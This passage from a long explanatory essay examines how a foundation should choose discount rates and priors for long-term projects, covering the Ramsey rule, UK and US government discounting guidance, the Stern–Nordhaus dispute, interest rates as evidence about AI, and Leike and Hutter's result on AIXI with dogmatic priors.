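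Markets and evolution also favour different discount rates. Among investors with equally accurate beliefs, markets favour the most patient. But Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that when people face independent risks of death, evolution favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate, and at a higher rate when the risks are shared. With 1% growth, 2% mortality and independent risks, the rate would be 3%, at which project A beats project B by 74 to 26. An investor who discounts at 1% would choose B, and would outlast an equally well-informed investor who discounts at 3%. Survival therefore can't show that a discount rate is correct, because markets and evolution can select different rates.

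The inference works best for beliefs. When equally patient people trade in complete markets, those with accurate beliefs prosper because the facts they are right about repeatedly affect the results. A foundation that has outlived many rivals probably knows something about investing, but its survival is weak evidence that its prior for project B is accurate, because B will succeed or fail only once, a century from now. A foundation that wants to exist in 500 years has good reason to be patient and avoid ruin, but one that would rather spend everything on project A and close has not made an error.

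## Splitting the discount rate into growth, hazard, uncertainty and impatience

The foundation can't work out from survival which discount rate to use for projects A and B, but many economists think facts determine most of the rate. An adviser can roughly forecast how much richer later generations will be and how likely they are to exist, and can allow for uncertainty in those forecasts. On this view, the only part left to choose is pure time preference, or impatience, which counts a benefit for less just because it comes later.

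### The Ramsey rule

The standard way to add up these parts comes from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a nation should save. Suppose each person consumes an amount c today, and consumption grows at a yearly rate g, compounded continuously. Consumption after t years is then c × e^(gt), which at low rates is close to c × (1 + g)^t. Suppose also that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone consuming c, where η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The discount rate then follows in three steps.

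1. An extra unit today adds c^(−η) to wellbeing.
2. An extra unit in t years goes to someone who already has c × e^(gt), so it adds only c^(−η) × e^(−ηgt).
3. If the adviser also marks down later wellbeing at a rate δ out of impatience, the second amount becomes c^(−η) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

Dividing the later amount by the earlier one leaves a discount factor of e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the discount rate is

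r = δ + ηg.

The term ηg is the wealth effect. If consumption grows 2% a year and η is 1, consumption doubles in 35 years, and even a perfectly patient adviser should value a unit of consumption then at half a unit now.

Growth is a fact about the future, but η is harder to classify because the standard model uses it to set how much to discount benefits to richer descendants, how much extra weight to give to poor people today, and how risk-averse to be. η equals the coefficient of relative risk aversion, so the table can use the values for Tom, Dick and Harriet.

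| η | Weight on a pound for someone with half the income | Discount rate at 2% growth, with no impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Tom) | 1.4 | 1% |
| 1 (Dick) | 2 | 2% |
| 2 (Harriet) | 4 | 4% |

So Harriet's caution about bets commits her to favouring the poor strongly and to discounting the future at four times Tom's rate. But someone could sensibly be cautious about bets and relaxed about inequality. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth alongside the chance that AI causes human extinction, acknowledges that its framework can't vary risk aversion separately from the willingness to shift consumption over time. Its results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a model with a separate parameter for each, but its mathematics is more complicated.

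Researchers can estimate η if it describes how people's wellbeing responds to income. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the UK government's rules for comparing costs and benefits over time, cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, though it uses 1.0. If η instead expresses how much a society ought to mind inequality, surveys of wellbeing can't determine its value.

### The chance that nobody is there

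Suppose civilisation has a chance h of ending each year. A benefit in t years reaches someone only if civilisation lasts that long, which has probability (1 − h)^t. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. At 1% it is 37%, and at 2% it is 13%. Multiplying a benefit by its chance of arriving gives its expected value, so an adviser can do it without believing that later people matter less. The hazard rate affects the calculation in the same way as impatience, and the full discount rate is approximately δ + h + ηg.

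This makes a 2% discount rate somewhat harder for a foundation to justify. If the foundation measures benefits in years of healthy life, it has no obvious reason to include the wealth effect, since a year of health isn't worth less to someone with a higher income. If it is also perfectly patient, the hazard is its only remaining reason to discount, and project A beats project B only if the hazard is above about 1.8% a year, which implies a less than 17% chance that civilisation survives the century. A foundation that wouldn't defend such a forecast must be discounting partly out of impatience.

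An adviser can easily count a hazard twice. If the 10% chance of success for project B already allows for wars and collapses, the adviser shouldn't also discount for them. A constant hazard is also unsuitable for evaluating a project meant to reduce that hazard, because it leaves out the project's main benefit. Cutting a yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.09% for a century, for example, raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.9 percentage points.

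### How the UK Treasury adds it up

HM Treasury publishes each component of its discount rate, which totalled 3.5% for many years. In 2025 it asked for an independent review, and *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended 3%, built up differently.

| Component | Guidance of February 2026 | Review of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wealth effect, ηg | 1.0 × 2.0% = 2.0% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
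| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards bond yields and other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Catastrophe or risk, L | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3.0% |

The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the government cut the headline rate to 3% in its November Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Freeman and Groom point out that consumption per person grew by an average of 2% a year from 1949 to 1999, but long-term forecasts are now nearer 1.5%. An adviser who still uses 2% is making a factual error rather than expressing a preference. The old value of η had a different problem, which was that HM Treasury used 1.0 to compare people at different dates but 1.3 to compare richer and poorer people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, partly for simplicity.

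The 1% for catastrophe can't be a forecast of extinction, or Britain would have only a 37% chance of lasting until 2126. Freeman and Groom say that it mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They keep the number but reinterpret it as a risk premium. Most public projects pay off best when the country is prosperous and people need the benefits least, so their benefits should be discounted more heavily. A pandemic preparedness programme pays off most in a crisis, and for such projects they replace the 1% with −0.5%. On their schedules, an expected benefit of £1,000 in 100 years is worth £78 today from an ordinary project and £339 from one that pays off in a crisis. The 1% premium is a compromise between the 0.5% or so that their welfare model supports and the 1.9% that market returns suggest.

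The remaining 0.5% is for impatience. Freeman and Groom say good evidence on it is scarce and consider both zero and 0.5% plausible. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, endorses zero because it finds any higher value hard to justify morally. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about emissions partly because they disagreed about this term. HM Treasury's February guidance asked officials to repeat any appraisal that runs beyond 50 years with impatience left out. This raises the present value of a £1,000 benefit in 100 years from £51 to £77. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and have officials report the undiscounted benefits over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

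Impatience makes up only a seventh of the 3.5%, but the rest is controversial too. Freeman and Groom consider growth rates from 1% to 1.75% and values of η from 1 to 1.5 plausible. The wealth effect could therefore be from 1% to 2.6%, and £1,000 in a century is worth £370 today at the lower rate and £75 at the higher.

Advisers must also decide what the growth term applies to. Under the February guidance, officials leave out the wealth effect for health benefits and discount them at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would convert health into money and then discount everything at one rate, and they suggest that the value of health could rise by about 2% a year. The table applies both approaches to the foundation's two projects, including the lower rates that each uses after 30 years.

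| Method | Project A | Project B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February guidance, units are money | 71 | 25 | A |
| February guidance, units are years of healthy life | 86 | 138 | B |
| Review, units are money | 74 | 39 | A |
| Review, units are years of healthy life | 91 | 282 | B |

Project A comes out ahead under both methods if the benefit is money, and project B does if it is health. The foundation would learn more by checking whether its benefits are measured in money or health than by debating whether to use a discount rate of 3% or 3.5%.

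### Why doubt about the rate lowers it

Suppose an adviser thinks the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with even chances, and will be the same every year. Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that the adviser should average the discount factors, because they multiply the benefit, rather than average the rates to get 4%.

| Delay | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate |
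|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 years | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |

If the discount rate could be either 1% or 7%, nearly all of the expected present value of a benefit a century away comes from the chance that the rate is 1%, because at 7% the benefit is worth almost nothing today. The longer the delay, the closer the equivalent single rate gets to the lowest rate the adviser thinks possible. At a flat 4%, project A is worth 67 and project B is worth 9, but with the averaged discount factors, A is worth 70 and B is worth 92.

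Uncertainty about the discount rate makes the equivalent rate fall with delay only if it persists. If the rate were drawn independently each year, with 1% and 7% equally likely, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay at about 4% for any delay.

Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose the foundation can pay £100 now for a certain £1,000 in 100 years. Under Weitzman's method, the £1,000 is worth £184 today, so the foundation should accept. But it could instead compare the £1,000 with what the £100 would become if invested. At 1% it would grow to £272 and at 7% to about £110,000, for an average of about £55,000, so the foundation should refuse. On Gollier's calculation the equivalent rate rises with the delay, to 6.3% after a century, although the beliefs are the same. Economists call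 this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

They resolved it together in 2010. Both calculations ignore how rich people will be when the money arrives. If interest rates are 7% for a century, people will be far richer than if rates are 1%, so an extra pound will matter much less to them. With logarithmic utility, consumption starts at the same level in both cases and ends up about 400 times higher at 7%, so a pound in the 1% case is worth about 400 times as much. Compared with investing the £100, the project leaves people £728 better off in the 1% case and about £109,000 worse off in the 7% case. Multiplied by 400, the £728 gain becomes about £290,000, which exceeds the loss, so the foundation should accept after all. The most it should pay is £184, the same as Weitzman's answer. With other utility functions the weights change, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

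HM Treasury gives the same reason for its falling rates. The February guidance applies 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The review replaces these rates with 3%, 2.5% and 2.25%. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs in British consumption since 1830 are too small and short-lived to justify much of a fall. Uncertainty about whether growth will settle into a persistently lower pattern does justify one. Many people in their survey expect growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

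### When a falling rate is a mistake

People's own discount rates often fall with delay too. In a standard example, someone prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, because the weight on a benefit after delay t is about 1/(1 + kt) instead of e^(−rt). Many economists consider it irrational.

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that it can be correct inference about an unknown hazard. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance that a promised reward is still available after t days is e^(−λt). Suppose the person doesn't know λ and thinks high values less likely than low ones, according to an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival chance over this distribution gives

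∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

which is exactly the hyperbolic curve. The reason is Bayes' rule. Each day that the reward survives is evidence that the hazard is low, so the person's estimate of it falls, from k at the start to k/(1 + kt).

If k is 20% a day, the £110 tomorrow is worth £91.67, so the person takes the £100 today. The £100 on day 30 is worth £14.29 and the £110 on day 31 is worth £15.28, so the person plans to wait. If the offer still stands on day 30, the estimated hazard has dropped to 2.9% a day and the £110 is worth £106.94, so the person waits as planned.

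The same reasoning applies to civilisation. If the yearly hazard is known to be 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If the hazard is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, the chance is 9%, because the hazard may be far lower. Different priors give different curves, but any lasting uncertainty about a constant hazard makes the effective hazard rate fall over time.

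Someone who is simply impatient learns nothing during the 30 days. On day 30 the £100 is available immediately and the £110 is a day away, so the person takes the £100 despite having planned to wait. Robert Strotz analysed this time-inconsistency in 1955 and showed that a person whose weights depend only on the delay from the present will, in general, keep to their plans only if their discount rate is constant. Anyone else can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan they expect to carry out. A foundation with this problem might put money in a trust that its later directors can't touch. If the foundation later regains the money and regrets the trust, it isn't clear whether the earlier or the later board was right.

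A government can make the same mistake with a falling schedule. Under the February guidance, an official choosing today between £100 in year 40 and £138 in year 50 would take the £138, because the rate between those years is 3% and £100 would grow to only £134. In year 40, an official who started the schedule afresh would use 3.5%, require £141 and take the £100. The change is reasonable if the intervening years showed that growth was strong and likely to stay so. If nobody has learned anything, the choice has changed only because the schedule was restarted. The government has committed to Freeman and Groom's proposal to review the rate every five years, which at least ties changes to new evidence on growth.

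### What interest rates reveal about AI

Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should follow the same sum, since they depend on how people weigh money now against money later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect it to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief should push long-term real rates up.

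With the review's values for impatience and η, expecting 10% growth gives a rate of 13%, while expecting ordinary growth of 1.5% and a 10% yearly chance of extinction gives 12.4%. A rate that high therefore wouldn't show whether people expected rapid growth or feared extinction. Actual rates are far lower. Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is further away than many people in the field think or markets are badly wrong about it. Freeman and Groom report that the real yield on British government bonds in June 2026 was still only 2.2% at 30 years and 2.0% at 40.

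Low rates are weaker evidence than this suggests, because other forces can lower them. Greater uncertainty about the future, for example, makes people save more as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, an extra dollar may keep more of its value if growth brings new kinds of goods to buy.

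Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, that means investors came to expect less growth, a lower chance of extinction, or both. It seems odd that new AI models would make investors expect less growth, and at least as odd that they would make investors less worried about extinction. If Maresca is right that AI can lower rates while growth soars, the fall in yields may not reflect either change.

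The foundation can use its own beliefs about AI even if bond prices don't reflect them. If it expects AI to make everyone rich, it should discount future money more heavily, but it has no reason to discount years of healthy life more heavily too. If it expects a 10% yearly chance of extinction for the next century, project A is worth 35 units and project B about 0.01.

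## Whether later benefits should count for less in themselves

Once the foundation has allowed for growth, hazard and its own uncertainty, any discount that remains is pure time preference. At 1.5% a year, one healthy year now counts for as much as 4.5 healthy years a century from now, 20 in two centuries and about 1,800 in five. Few people object when someone prefers a holiday this summer to one next summer, since the same person would do the waiting and get the benefit. The dispute is about giving less weight to the wellbeing of other people, who have no say in the decision.

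### The case for counting everyone equally

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, refused to discount later wellbeing and wrote that the practice is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had reached the same view in the nineteenth century. He thought that, from an impartial point of view, the value of someone's happiness cannot depend on when they live.

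Derek Parfit compared time with distance. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad if it happens a hundred years later or a hundred miles away. He accepted that later benefits are often less certain, or go to richer people. But the weight of these reasons doesn't grow at a steady yearly rate, so he thought an adviser should apply each one directly where it holds. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* likewise concludes that, for climate change, discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the ethical considerations behind them.

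Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. At a pure time preference rate of only 1% a year, an adviser at Cleopatra's court should have let more than 700 million people die today to save one person then. John Broome accepts discounting goods because of the wealth effect but sees no reason to discount wellbeing itself, since a healthy year is worth as much to someone living in 2126 as to someone living in 2026.

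All these arguments take an impartial point of view, which Ramsey himself didn't always take. In an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, he said that the present is no less valuable because the future is blank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. If so, he thought it acceptable to discount the future for himself but wrong for a nation to do so.

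### What a zero rate can demand

The same paper contains the material for the best-known objection. Ramsey assumed that wellbeing has a ceiling, which he called bliss, and showed that a society should save until

saving × marginal utility of money = bliss − current utility.

In Ramsey's example, bliss, the highest attainable utility, is 8, and a family with £500 a year that spends £200 has a utility of 3. An extra pound of spending at that level adds about 1/60 to utility, so the family should save £300, because 300/60 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow both thought that such results count against a zero discount rate.

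A simpler model shows how much of the sacrifice comes from impatience and how much from η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose all income comes from capital that earns 5% a year, and technology never improves. With impatience δ, consumption should grow at (5% − δ)/η a year, and wealth must grow at the same rate. Since wealth grows at 5% times the share of income saved, the best share to save is (5% − δ)/(η × 5%).

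| η | Best share to save if δ = 0.1% | Best share to save if δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 35% |
| 3 | 33% | 23% |

Nobody would ask a society to save 98% of its income, but raising δ to 1.5% only lowers the figure to 70%. Raising η to 3 instead lowers it more. The model also exaggerates the problem because it ignores the better technology that later generations usually inherit whether or not anyone saves for them. In the standard growth model, suppose consumption grows 1.5% a year, η is 1, capital earns 30% of income and 5% of capital wears out each year. The best saving rate, including replacement of worn-out capital, is then about 30% with a δ of 0.1% and 24% with a δ of 1.5%. Many countries already save about that much.

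Parfit replied more generally that if a generation may refuse to give up too much, this limits how much others can ask of it, and a discount rate is a bad way to represent that limit. A foundation that discounts at 1.5% a year should refuse to give up one healthy year now to provide 80 healthy years in three centuries, although giving up that year would hardly be an extreme sacrifice.

*The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2006) describes a similar problem in the 2006 review of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. William Nordhaus imagines a flaw in the climate that will cost the world 0.01% of output every year forever, starting in two centuries. He calculates that the Review's method would justify paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it.

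This figure seems too high, but the point still holds. Stern used logarithmic utility, under which losing 0.01% of consumption does the same harm to rich and poor generations, so only the weight on each year matters. With discounting at 0.1% a year, all the years after the first two centuries count for as much as about 820 years at full weight, which would justify giving up about 8% of one year's consumption to prevent the loss. At 1.5%, they count for as much as about 3.3 years, which would justify giving up 0.03%. Nordhaus finds his result absurd, but if civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the 8% is no larger than the expected total of the later losses. The assumption that anyone could predict such a small loss so far ahead seems the hardest part to believe.

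Koopmans also worried that if humanity lasts forever and nobody discounts, most plans produce an infinite total of wellbeing, so an adviser can't rank them by their totals. Ramsey avoided this problem by adding up the shortfalls from bliss. A small constant hazard also avoids it by making the expected total finite, as long as yearly wellbeing doesn't grow too fast. This is a reason to include a hazard rate, which an impartial adviser would do anyway.

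### What people's saving reveals

Nordhaus argues mainly that discount rates should fit what people do. The return on capital and the growth of consumption are observable, and the Ramsey rule links them to δ and η. If capital returns 5.5% a year and consumption grows 2%, then δ must be 3.5% if η is 1, 1.5% if η is 2, and −0.5% if η is 3. An adviser who picks both parameters on ethical grounds will usually get a model in which people save much more or much less than they do in reality.

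This restricts the combination of δ and η without fixing either one. The result also depends on which return the adviser uses. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, report that government bonds around the world returned about 1.8% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016. With growth of 1.6% and an η of 1, that implies a δ of only 0.2%. Company shares and other risky capital have higher returns partly because investors want compensation for the risk.

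Critics also ask whose behaviour the returns reflect. *Discounting Nordhaus* uses classical growth theory, in which the owners of capital do the saving, to argue that Nordhaus's method attributes the preferences of capital owners to the whole society. People who haven't been born don't buy or sell anything, so interest rates mostly show how people now alive weigh their own earlier and later consumption.

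Nordhaus has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on impatience. If $4 billion invested at 5.5% would grow to about $1 trillion in a century, it is wasteful to spend $50 billion now to prevent a $1 trillion loss then. An adviser who weighs every generation equally should accept this, provided that somebody invests the $4 billion, the return lasts for a century and the money reaches the people who suffer the loss. If nobody will set the money aside, the adviser should compare the spending with whatever would actually happen to the money.

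### Special concern for people near us in time

Most people think parents may favour their own children over strangers. Perhaps a generation may likewise favour its children over its distant descendants. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* criticises Stern for ignoring this kind of ethics, which it traces to David Hume. It adds that this ethics implies a positive rate of pure time preference and probably matches public attitudes around the world.

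Parfit thought the analogy with family ties supports much less than a discount rate. People may owe more to their children than to their grandchildren, but the difference should stop growing once the relationship is no closer than that between strangers. Under a constant discount rate, the weight given to later people keeps falling towards zero. Special concern also seems to affect whom we help, but it does not permit us to leave glass where a stranger's child will step on it. A weight that fell for a few generations and then levelled off would meet the first objection, but a government that restarted the schedule with each generation would keep changing its plans.

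Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, defends discounting for kinship against Parfit's objections but identifies several limitations. He argues that these largely disappear when the global community as a whole is deciding, as with climate change. This is plausible because a parent's reasons for favouring one child have little bearing on a ministry's choices, while humanity as a whole might have a special relationship with the next generation.

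But even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the present generation may favour some people, not that later wellbeing is less valuable. Each later generation could say the same about itself. A family trust can still appeal to this reason for impatience, but a foundation with a mission to help people wherever and whenever they live has given it up.

### How much of the Stern–Nordhaus dispute is about impatience

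Stern's central discount rate was 1.4%, and Nordhaus's later model used a rate of about 5.5%. The first two rows of the table show the sum behind each rate. The last two rows swap only the value of δ. The final column uses continuous compounding.

| Assumptions | δ | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 billion |
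| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $61 billion |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0% | 4.1% | $17 billion |

In 2006, Nordhaus blamed the Stern Review's conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting", meaning its near-zero δ. δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates. The other 2.7 come from the wealth effect, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus. Doubling η adds between 1.3 and 2 points, depending on the growth rate, and Nordhaus's higher growth forecast adds the rest. Stern's δ of 0.1% represents the annual chance of human extinction, so his pure time preference is zero.

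Drupp and colleagues give Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which follows from his δ and η if growth slows to 1.5%. At that rate the trillion is worth about $11 billion, so the disagreement is still large.

If the benefits are measured in years of healthy life, the wealth effect drops out and the foundation would choose project B with either Stern's δ or Nordhaus's. B beats A by 452 to 99 with Stern's value and by 112 to 86 with Nordhaus's. If the benefits are measured in money, B still beats A at Stern's full rate, by 123 to 87, but A beats B at Nordhaus's, by 58 to 2.

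### What discounting experts recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 gave numerical answers. The questions were about public projects with effects over more than 100 years, with the benefits already adjusted for risk.

| Question | Mean | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% to 8% |
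| η | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.7% | 1.6% | −2% to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.4% | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 0% to 10% |

The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but only 38% of the experts surveyed gave 0.1% or less. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim in a 2014 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report of a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero rate.

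The experts agreed more about the final discount rate. 77% would accept 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer would accept Stern's 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's 4.5% (31%). But the typical expert was comfortable with any rate from 1% to 3.5%, so it is not very surprising that most would accept 2%. The range from 1% to 3% also leaves room for large disagreement, since a benefit a century away is worth about seven times as much at 1% as at 3%.

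The experts disagreed about both the ethics and the facts. Their answers varied on every component of the discount rate, and relative to the average they varied most on pure time preference. Most of them did not reach their recommended rate by adding the components together. Applying the Ramsey rule to their own answers gives an average of 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average they recommended, and only 36 of them recommended exactly what the rule implies. Some explained that they had lowered their rate because growth is uncertain or because environmental goods will become scarcer.

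Drupp and colleagues also asked how much weight governments should give to justice between generations and how much to expected returns on financial assets. Eighty percent of the experts wanted both to count, with an average weight of 62% on justice. An expert who put all the weight on returns would typically recommend a discount rate two percentage points higher than one who put it all on justice. It is unclear how much authority the survey has on how to weigh the two, because economists who publish on discounting know a great deal about growth and interest rates but have no special expertise in what people owe their descendants.

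### How the United States chose its rate

American officials have mostly tried to avoid the ethical question by using market rates. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, told federal agencies to use two rates. The 3% rate represented the return on people's savings, and the 7% rate the return on private capital. At 3%, the trillion-dollar loss is worth about $50 billion today, and at 7% less than $1 billion.

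In 2023 OMB repeated the calculation behind the 3% with newer data. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describe the method as a 30-year average of interest rates, now covering 1993 to 2022. The rate was 1.7% in the draft circular and 2% in the final version, published in November 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB planned to update the figure every three years. OMB also set long-term rates that fell from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172.

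OMB dropped the 7% discount rate. *Circular A-4 (2025)* explains that agencies would instead use a "shadow price of capital", counting each dollar of lost investment as worth more than a dollar of lost consumption and then discounting everything at the lower rate. The old method gave less weight to distant effects because of the return on capital, even when a regulation displaced no investment.

The revision mainly reflected changed facts, and some of its critics also argued about facts. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, doubted that a 30-year average was a good guide after two years of high inflation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, from a group that campaigns against regulation, called the rate a "normative policy choice made by the analyst". This seems right even for a rate taken from the bond market, because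 someone has to decide that today's savers should represent later generations.

*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. President Trump revoked it on 31 January 2025 by executive order, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", and OMB restored the 2003 version in February. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency then told its staff to change the rates they used.

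In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same for the companion guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version, which sets a standard rate of 7%. The 2023 circular had changed much besides discounting, so its withdrawal doesn't prove that the administration objected to 2% in particular. But no new evidence about interest rates prompted the return to 3% and 7%, and the restored 3% is based on what savers earned in the three decades before 2003.

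## Whether evidence or logic can settle the right prior

Project B's chance of success has no published value, unlike the discount rate, which American officials can look up in a circular. The foundation's adviser has mostly used 10%, but at 1% the adviser would recommend project A instead. Objectivist philosophers think that a body of evidence, even a thin one, makes exactly one probability rational. Permissivists think that the same evidence can make several probabilities rational, so one adviser could reasonably use 1% and another 10%. Others think that thin evidence supports no single number, and that the adviser should hold an imprecise credence such as "between 1% and 10%".

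### Priors from logic

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Under this rule, someone who knows nothing about a coin should give heads a probability of one half. But the answer can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of a book drawn from a shelf of single-coloured covers. The chance of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one divided by the number of colours if each colour is a separate possibility. Similarly, Project B's chance of success is 50% if the possibilities are success and failure, but 25% if failure is split into technical failure, loss of funding and war.

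Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason. Greaves thinks they go too far, since statisticians often start medical trials from flat priors and few people distrust their doctors because of it. She also defends the principle for cases where the possible effects come in matching pairs. Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. An adviser can therefore ignore such effects. The same reasoning doesn't apply to project B's chance of success, because the reasons to expect success don't pair up with the reasons to expect failure.

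In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes extended the principle to cases where one has some information. His rule is to choose the probabilities p_i that fit the known facts and otherwise make the entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, as large as possible. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so with no facts the rule gives every outcome the same probability. If all one knows about a die is that its rolls average 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, a one has a 5% chance under the rule, a six has a 35% chance, and the other numbers fall in between. The rule gives a unique answer only after someone has listed the possible outcomes.

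Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prior seems to remove the need to list hypotheses, because it covers every hypothesis that a computer program can represent. A program n bits long gets weight 2^−n, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. This turns the old preference for simple explanations into a formula. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but an objectivist can treat it as an ideal to approximate.

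However, a program's length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a hypothesis's weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this matters little for ordinary prediction. If a sequence follows a definite rule, Solomonoff's method makes only a limited number of mistakes in predicting it, and a different machine raises that limit by a constant. Twenty extra mistakes matter little over a million predictions, but at one prediction a century they would take 2,000 years.

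### A perfect agent with a bad prior

Marcus Hutter built an ideal agent, AIXI, on Solomonoff's idea. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It uses a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across the same weighted environments. If a formal definition could settle the right prior, this one would be a good candidate.

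Leike and Hutter prove that it can't. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, works as follows, with numbers added here for illustration.

1. Pick any dull policy, such as always pressing the same button, and suppose it earns an expected reward of 0.02 at every step.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves just as the agent's ordinary prior predicts while the agent keeps to the policy, but pays nothing ever again once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
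3. Give this environment a weight of 99% and the ordinary prior 1%. The mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.
4. While the agent presses the button, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence ever reduces the 99%.
5. Trying another button has at most a 1% chance of paying anything, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. The agent keeps pressing the first button.

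This is correct reasoning from the prior, even if another button would give a reward of 1 every time. In a game of predicting binary digits, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets a third of the digits right, when tossing a coin would get half. Such an agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with the ordinary prior. An agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable bad prior. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime finds every action equally good.

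Solomonoff's method avoids this because a forecaster sees what happens whatever the forecast was, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it tries. The foundation is like the agent. If its adviser starts at 1% for every project like B, the foundation will never fund one, so it will never see the successes that might have changed the adviser's mind. An observer couldn't tell from its funding record whether the foundation was pessimistic or just cautious.

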